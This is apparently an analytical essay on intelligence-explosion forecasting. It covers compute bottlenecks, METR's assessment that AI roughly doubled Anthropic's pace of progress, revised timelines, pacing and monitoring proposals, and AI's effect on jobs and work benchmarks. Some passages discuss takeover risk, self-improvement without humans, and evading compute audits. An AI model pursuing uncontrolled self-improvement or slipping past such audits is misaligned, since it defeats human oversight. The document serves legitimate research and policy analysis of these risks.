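| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
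| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, effort eventually stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows however favourable *r* looked. The only exception is if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

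### Two opposite answers from the same data

Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, but AI research isn't much like manufacturing, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, companies have a reason to use more of it per employee. The more strongly they respond, the more easily computing must replace people. Computing became much cheaper over the period, and these companies bought far more of it per employee. That gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that a shortage of computing would hardly hold back an explosion.

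They then allowed for the growing size of the models. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, cheaper computing doesn't make an experiment cheaper, because the experiments keep growing. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

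We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. On that assumption, a company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so the data don't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate has a different weakness, because if computing by itself were the right measure, taking the size of the largest models into account shouldn't have changed the answer so much.

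### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the elasticities economists find elsewhere are too low for AI research. Those elasticities usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everybody at a company were as good as its best employee. A very good researcher might get more out of each experiment by choosing it carefully, finding bugs before it runs, and stopping it as soon as the result is clear.

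More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, both inputs grow at the same rate. The elasticity then no longer matters, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as in the original equation. But this holds only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative while the best models keep growing.

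There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing power, yet algorithms kept improving.

Neither point is conclusive. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering which new design will still work at that size. And while near-frontier experiments were becoming scarcer, researchers had more and more computing power for smaller ones, so the record doesn't show what happens when total computing power stops growing. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, and by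 checking how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford experiments at the largest sizes.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing makes little difference early in an explosion but could stop it later. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it) will increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

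Training time also limits how fast AI research can speed itself up. A new leading model takes about three months to train, and adding researchers can't shorten a run that has already started. But a company could use some of its efficiency gains to make runs shorter. For example, with a 30-fold gain, it could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Each generation of models would then improve less than it otherwise could, so training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

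### How far software alone could go

An intelligence explosion will eventually stop, because software needs some minimum amount of computation to do an expert's work. Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to that limit by comparing AI with people. They estimated that the learning a person does by adulthood requires about 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10²⁸ to train. By these figures, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently. They expect that software could do better still, because people live too briefly to read very much and spend little of their lives studying any one subject. In total, they guessed that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient, and they call this the largest uncertainty in their model.

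In their simulations, where *r* fell towards zero as software neared that limit, the explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Three years of recent progress is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, or from GPT-3.5 to o3. These results assume an elasticity of 1 and no growth in computing. The odds would be lower if computing ran short and higher if more computers were added.

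### Chips and factories

If software can't sustain an explosion by itself, AI might still cause one by also improving and building computers. In the equation, research effort is computing power times software efficiency. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency *r* times and computing power *s* times, the effort available doubles *r* + *s* times. Growth can accelerate if that sum exceeds 1, even when neither number does. For example, if *r* is 0.7, progress would slow down with fixed hardware, but an *s* of 0.5 would bring the sum to 1.2, so growth could accelerate.

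Historical returns to chip research look high. Forethought reports that between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative spending on AI chip research and development halved the cost of computing about five times, though it thinks this may be an overestimate. That spending paid for equipment and experiments as well as researchers, so adding AI researchers alone would achieve less.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate chip technology, in which AI designs better chips and ways of making them, from chip production, in which AI and robots build more factories. They compared each feedback loop with the one in software:

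| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate by itself | Possible gain in effective computing on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | A further 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | A further 10⁵ times |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. These estimates are judgements that leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow AI progress.

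The production loop gets the best odds because it hardly depends on new ideas. If robots can build everything that a robot factory needs, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster still. Scarce raw materials would slow this growth.

But the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but producing as many AI chips as already exist takes about a year, judging by sales growth. A new chip factory takes years to build. These delays would slow the feedback, as the late neutrons did in the first nuclear reactor. If software alone can't sustain an explosion but software and hardware together can, AI may follow roughly the gradual path for several years before progress becomes explosive. AI could shorten the delays by finding faster ways to build, but it would first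 need enough robots to do the building.

### A sudden jump from a different kind of AI

All these estimates describe many improvements that add up over time, but Byrnes expects a single discovery to matter far more. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that after language models level off, somebody will find a simpler learning method that works more like the human brain. Once it can do something impressive that language models can't, he thinks getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. By his account, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

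Byrnes thinks human writing makes a language model useful early but doesn't take it much further. A brain-like learner would have to work out almost everything for itself. Reaching human level would be the hard part, and the same method should then take it well past that level with little extra research. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took much more work to get to the level of a skilled player than to get from there to far beyond any human. There is also obvious room to improve on the human brain, since a computer could run a larger, faster version and make many copies that share what they learn.

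In this scenario *r* hardly matters, because human researchers could make the whole jump without AI having to improve itself. Better AI researchers might speed up the last part, but by then the new system would already be far more capable than people.

Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version should come first applies here too. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier, though he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His main reply is that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive work but still keeps it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of one.

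Experience is an obvious candidate, because a system learning to run a company or develop a drug would get feedback far more slowly than AlphaZero did. Byrnes would answer that people learn such things from much less experience than today's AI needs, which is true, but people still take years to learn them.

Byrnes also thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, in perhaps a couple of weeks. A card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 300 years to perform the 10²⁴ that Davidson and Houlden use for human learning. Either the brain's learning takes far less computation than they suppose, or Byrnes's estimate is much too low. His estimate rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and nobody has a working theory of that yet.

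The prediction would threaten the gradual path even if the figure were less extreme. If a new method needed a hundred ordinary data-centre chips, many small research groups could still obtain them. Byrnes expects that such a system might never go on sale before it became superintelligent, because its developers would gain more from improving it than from selling an early version. If he is right, a long plateau in language models would be no protection, and neither their test scores nor economic growth would give any warning.

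## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The estimates of *r* come from research that people did, or from guesses about research that AI may one day do alone. AI already does a growing part of the work at the leading laboratories, so it should be possible to measure how much it helps. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses with AI assistance than it would if the same researchers worked without it. This is hard to measure because no company runs an otherwise identical research effort without AI for comparison.

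### Asking people and counting code

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may be unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

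The 19% figure measures the effect of early-2025 tools, not today's. But even after doing the work, the developers were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down, which is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where it helped most.

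Employees of AI companies report much bigger gains. In a survey discussed by the commenter wunan, heavy users put their own gain at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. Wunan doesn't believe these estimates, partly because of METR's trial. Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that size very unlikely. It explains that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would happily give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

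In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report based partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier studies had shown that people answer such questions badly.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports a larger figure from a recurring internal test in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But most research lacks the fixed goal and simple measure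 of progress that this test has.

Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. Under one standard economic formula, a researcher's output is proportional to

code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of the job that consists of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^*s* times as much research. That is 2 times if coding is a third of the job, and 2.8 times if it is half. Kwa (2026) tried several models and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in all of them, but other people at METR disagree.

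The calculation assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human code. If AI uses three lines where a person would use one, the eightfold increase is only a 2.7-fold increase, and the gain falls to between 1.4 and 1.6. Even a correct figure for researchers' output would not measure how much faster research is going, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

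### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to compare how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved before AI could help much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this at Anthropic. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

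The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR tried several ways of calculating the change.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
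| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These numbers measure performance on well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. METR is unsure how closely they track broader real-world ability, and many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated.

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline claim. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Choices like this matter because the index has to estimate both each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability.

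The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz says that with the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from a new, larger class of model happens once, while a faster rate continues.

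METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a plausible alternative explanation for at least the early part, and nostalgebraist suspects it caused the same kind of acceleration at OpenAI a year earlier.

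METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

### The missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the specific evidence that training compute was not the cause.

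Midway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its access to companies.

Mowshowitz thinks the published argument is only the part METR could show, and that its full case is stronger. He may be right, since METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic later removed. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

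Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

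A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

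### From a doubled pace to a speed-up of 1.7

When the pace of progress doubles, the research speed-up is less than 2, because AI is not responsible for all of the increase. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, other causes account for 0.2, so the same researchers without AI would progress at a pace of 1.2. The research speed-up is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

The answer is sensitive to both inputs:

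| New pace, relative to the old | Speed-up if AI caused 50% of the increase | Speed-up if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

At the bottom of METR's range, AI would hardly affect research. A speed-up of 1.7 is a reasonable central figure, but nobody has measured it the way METR measured the developers' working time.

If the figure is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than 1.7 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling in the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. If larger runs supplied half of the old pace and better methods the other half, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods supplied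 two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so speeding up progress 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She compares this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, rather than to hiring ten times as many people, which would achieve much less.

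Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, and Cotra notes that this matches the estimate well. But people judge their own gains poorly, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. The estimate also depends heavily on the weight given to computing. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of only one-third, which means that for methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must increase by the cube of that, or 8 to 27 times. Anyone who thinks both that experiments are the main bottleneck and that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress has to believe that researchers have become extraordinarily productive. It may be easier to believe that experiments limit progress less than Ho and Whitfill assumed, or that METR's estimate is too high.

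### Where the models are still weak

METR's regular tests of public models also show rapid progress. METR gives models tasks that people have done, and rates each task by how long it took those people. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

The update for the fourth quarter of 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical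 arguments.

Designing good tests and deciding what to study next are normal parts of AI research. The finding supports Cotton-Barratt and Dearnaley's doubts about tasks like these, where feedback is slow or unclear.

It also helps explain how AI could greatly speed up a laboratory without running it. People can choose the direction and leave the models to write the code, run the experiments and look for bugs. The judgements people still make would then limit the speed-up until models became good at those too. However, the quarterly update covers public models, and companies have stronger ones internally.

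### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's assessment changed several forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when AI will be able to take over AI research. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

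The group's forecast dates had already been getting earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

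In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said on November 10 that they all now expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's assessment, from which they derive a speed-up in AI research of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

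They used several methods to get a new date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations from their existing model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much research help each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
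| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than five methods might suggest, because most of them depend on Anthropic's recent progress or on what its staff report. If METR's 1.9 is really 1.4, several of these dates would move together. Keeping only the matching simulations also assumes that the world really is one of the unusual cases, to which the model gave less than a 4% chance. The model or the measurement may be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but could not reach strong conclusions.

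These methods may also be too cautious, because all but the simulations ignore the further acceleration that more automation would bring. But when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because that implied slower growth than most of the matching simulations had.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

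Erdil has long argued that software progress depends on more computing power for experiments as well as more researchers, so automating the researchers alone would not keep it accelerating. He also thinks people focus on what models do impressively and underestimate how many ordinary human abilities the models still lack. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, which would be useful but far from replacing everybody.

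The two forecasts are closer than their dates make them look. The 2040 median is for full automation, a more demanding milestone than automating AI research. Erdil also agrees with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance is high enough for society to need a serious plan. A 20% chance of an explosion within about two years would make the gradual path more likely in Erdil's view, but not likely enough to predict confidently.

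The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's views used to be closer to Erdil's. For a year and a half he argued that models are less useful at work than they seem because they can't learn on the job as people do. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. One reader who used AI all day at work saw no sign of this, and asked whether Patel had a real job that involved doing the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that models still lack basic learning abilities and that it is a mistake to think GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. His new view therefore requires only that models be good enough at improving AI, which has many more checkable results than most office jobs, even if they aren't good employees yet.

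Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff made this debate measurable, has revised his forecast further. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz collects other revised forecasts but notes that many sceptics remain (*Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

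### What the speed-up implies about the returns to research

A speed-up of 1.7 can't be used to tell whether *r* is above 1, the condition for software progress to accelerate by itself. In the growth equation, if AI assistance multiplies research effort by some factor, the pace of software progress is multiplied by that factor to the power λ. If the 1.7 applied to software alone, AI would have multiplied effective effort by 2.4 if λ were 0.6, or by 3.8 if λ were 0.4. The other exponent, β, is needed to calculate *r*, but it cancels out of the comparison because the same ideas are equally hard to find with or without AI.

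If the speed-up stayed at 1.7, a decade's worth of progress would take about six years, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Whether there is one depends on how much the speed-up grows as the models improve.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop at 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch index, and estimated the actual gain at 9%. Cotra's numbers allow a rough check. If labour productivity at Anthropic rose tenfold in a year when its models gained 29 points, each point added about 8%. If AI had already doubled productivity by the start of that year, leaving a fivefold rise, each point added about 6%. Both are well short of 15%. The check is not conclusive, because Anthropic's index differs slightly from Epoch's and the tenfold gain is itself a guess. But it shows that AI can double the pace of research while the feedback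 loop remains too weak to sustain itself.

Lifland and colleagues argue that each benchmark point must recently have been adding more than earlier points did. If that continues, progress could cross the threshold without any visible break in the benchmark scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. So the evidence now contradicts any version of the gradual path in which AI contributes little to AI research. It leaves open a version in which AI's contribution is large but soon stops growing.

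### A gradual path by choice

Progress might also stay gradual because people decide to slow it down. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would just change who was in the lead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Trent described existential risk as marketing for Anthropic and the proposed slowdown as a barrier to competitors.

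Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI development together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its chip export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

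Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI would set speed limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. For example, a company might agree not to train a base model with a loss below 0.70 until it had a reliable way to detect deception. Loss is a useful measure because developers can forecast it before an expensive run, so they would know in advance which runs would break the limit.

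Anthropic supports shared measures but doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could keep its loss above the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. The companies would also have to agree on a common test and keep it out of everyone's training data.

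In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last of these is in tension with Anthropic's decision to withdraw METR's check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

Computing power may be the easiest of these to limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share of computing power that goes to each use. In its example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, that cut would reduce research effort by a little over half if the researchers stayed the same. This would roughly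 cancel a doubling of the pace, at least until the AI researchers became more productive again. Companies would have a strong incentive to disguise capabilities research as other work. Dean and Larsen admit that simple logging would not withstand this, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%.

Christiano wants companies to go further and stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down.

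Governments and companies have agreed on much less than that. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the industry. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts OpenAI among the companies that want to pace development. But in November Amodei was still describing possible legislation, and for now the companies would have to enforce any speed limit on themselves.

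## How near-human models change tasks and jobs

Even if companies agree to slow the development of more capable models, the ones they already sell can do a good deal of paid work. How many workers these models replace depends on how good they are, how customers respond to lower prices, and how firms organise themselves.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often model a job as a bundle of tasks. A translator drafts text, looks up terms, checks the draft, discusses tone with the client, and sends invoices. AI might take over the drafting, speed up the checking, and leave the client discussions to the translator. It might also create a new task, such as correcting machine-written drafts. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard version of this model before ChatGPT existed.

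An occupation's task exposure is the share of its tasks that current AI could do or substantially speed up. An exposure of 60% doesn't mean 60% of workers lose their jobs, because customers usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand measures how much more. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 2% at an elasticity of 2.

Suppose there are 1,000 translators and AI takes over 60% of their hours, so each page needs only 40% as much human time. Suppose also that AI costs almost nothing, wages don't change, and competition forces agencies to give customers the whole saving. The price then falls to 40% of what it was. If the elasticity is *ε*, sales are multiplied by 0.4^(−*ε*), and the number of translators needed is multiplied by

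0.4 × 0.4^(−*ε*) = 0.4^(1 − *ε*)

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 58% more pages, but agencies need only 632 translators. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy more than six times as many pages, and agencies need 2,500 translators. With an elasticity of exactly 1, employment doesn't change.

In practice AI isn't free, and agencies may keep part of the saving. The less the price falls, the less new demand there is to make up for the lost hours:

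| New price, as a share of the old | Translators needed, elasticity 0.5 | Translators needed, elasticity 2 | Elasticity that keeps employment at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 632 | 2,500 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 566 | 1,600 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 478 | 816 | 2.6 |

So employment can fall even when demand is quite elastic, if the price drops by only 30%.

Demand also doesn't stay elastic forever, since people want only so much translation. And the effect reverses when AI can do everything. In the first row's conditions, with an elasticity of 2, employment would rise fivefold if AI did 80% of the hours, but drop to zero if it did all of them. An occupation can grow for years while AI takes over most of its work and then collapse when AI takes over the rest, so rising employment is poor evidence that a job is safe.

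### Tests built from paid work

Exposure estimates are usually based on judgements about what AI could do. A few tests directly measure what it can do by giving models the kinds of work people are paid to do.

OpenAI's *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) drew the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, the test covers the highest-earning mainly digital occupations in each sector, and the tasks involve producing work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

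When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% in April 2026.

Newer models do better still, but the rankings that include them mostly compare models with one another. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual rating formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two, but the ratings don't measure how often either would beat a person.

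Models look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark's 240 real freelance projects, which span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The model gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver a finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

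The best model could do this for 2.5% of projects when the index came out. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 did it for 38 of 240 projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 has since had two successors, so the current figure is probably higher.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap must come from differences in the kind of work. Models are good at producing documents, but a freelance project may require a 3D model, a synchronised soundtrack or an accurate floor plan, which the AI has to make with professional software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

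The Center for AI Safety also found that projects which took people longer were no harder for the models. Current AI can't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a professional, but it can finish in minutes some programming that takes a person hours. So METR's measure of task length, which works well for software, doesn't carry over to this mixture of jobs.

Even a perfect score on either test wouldn't mean that AI could do the jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files.

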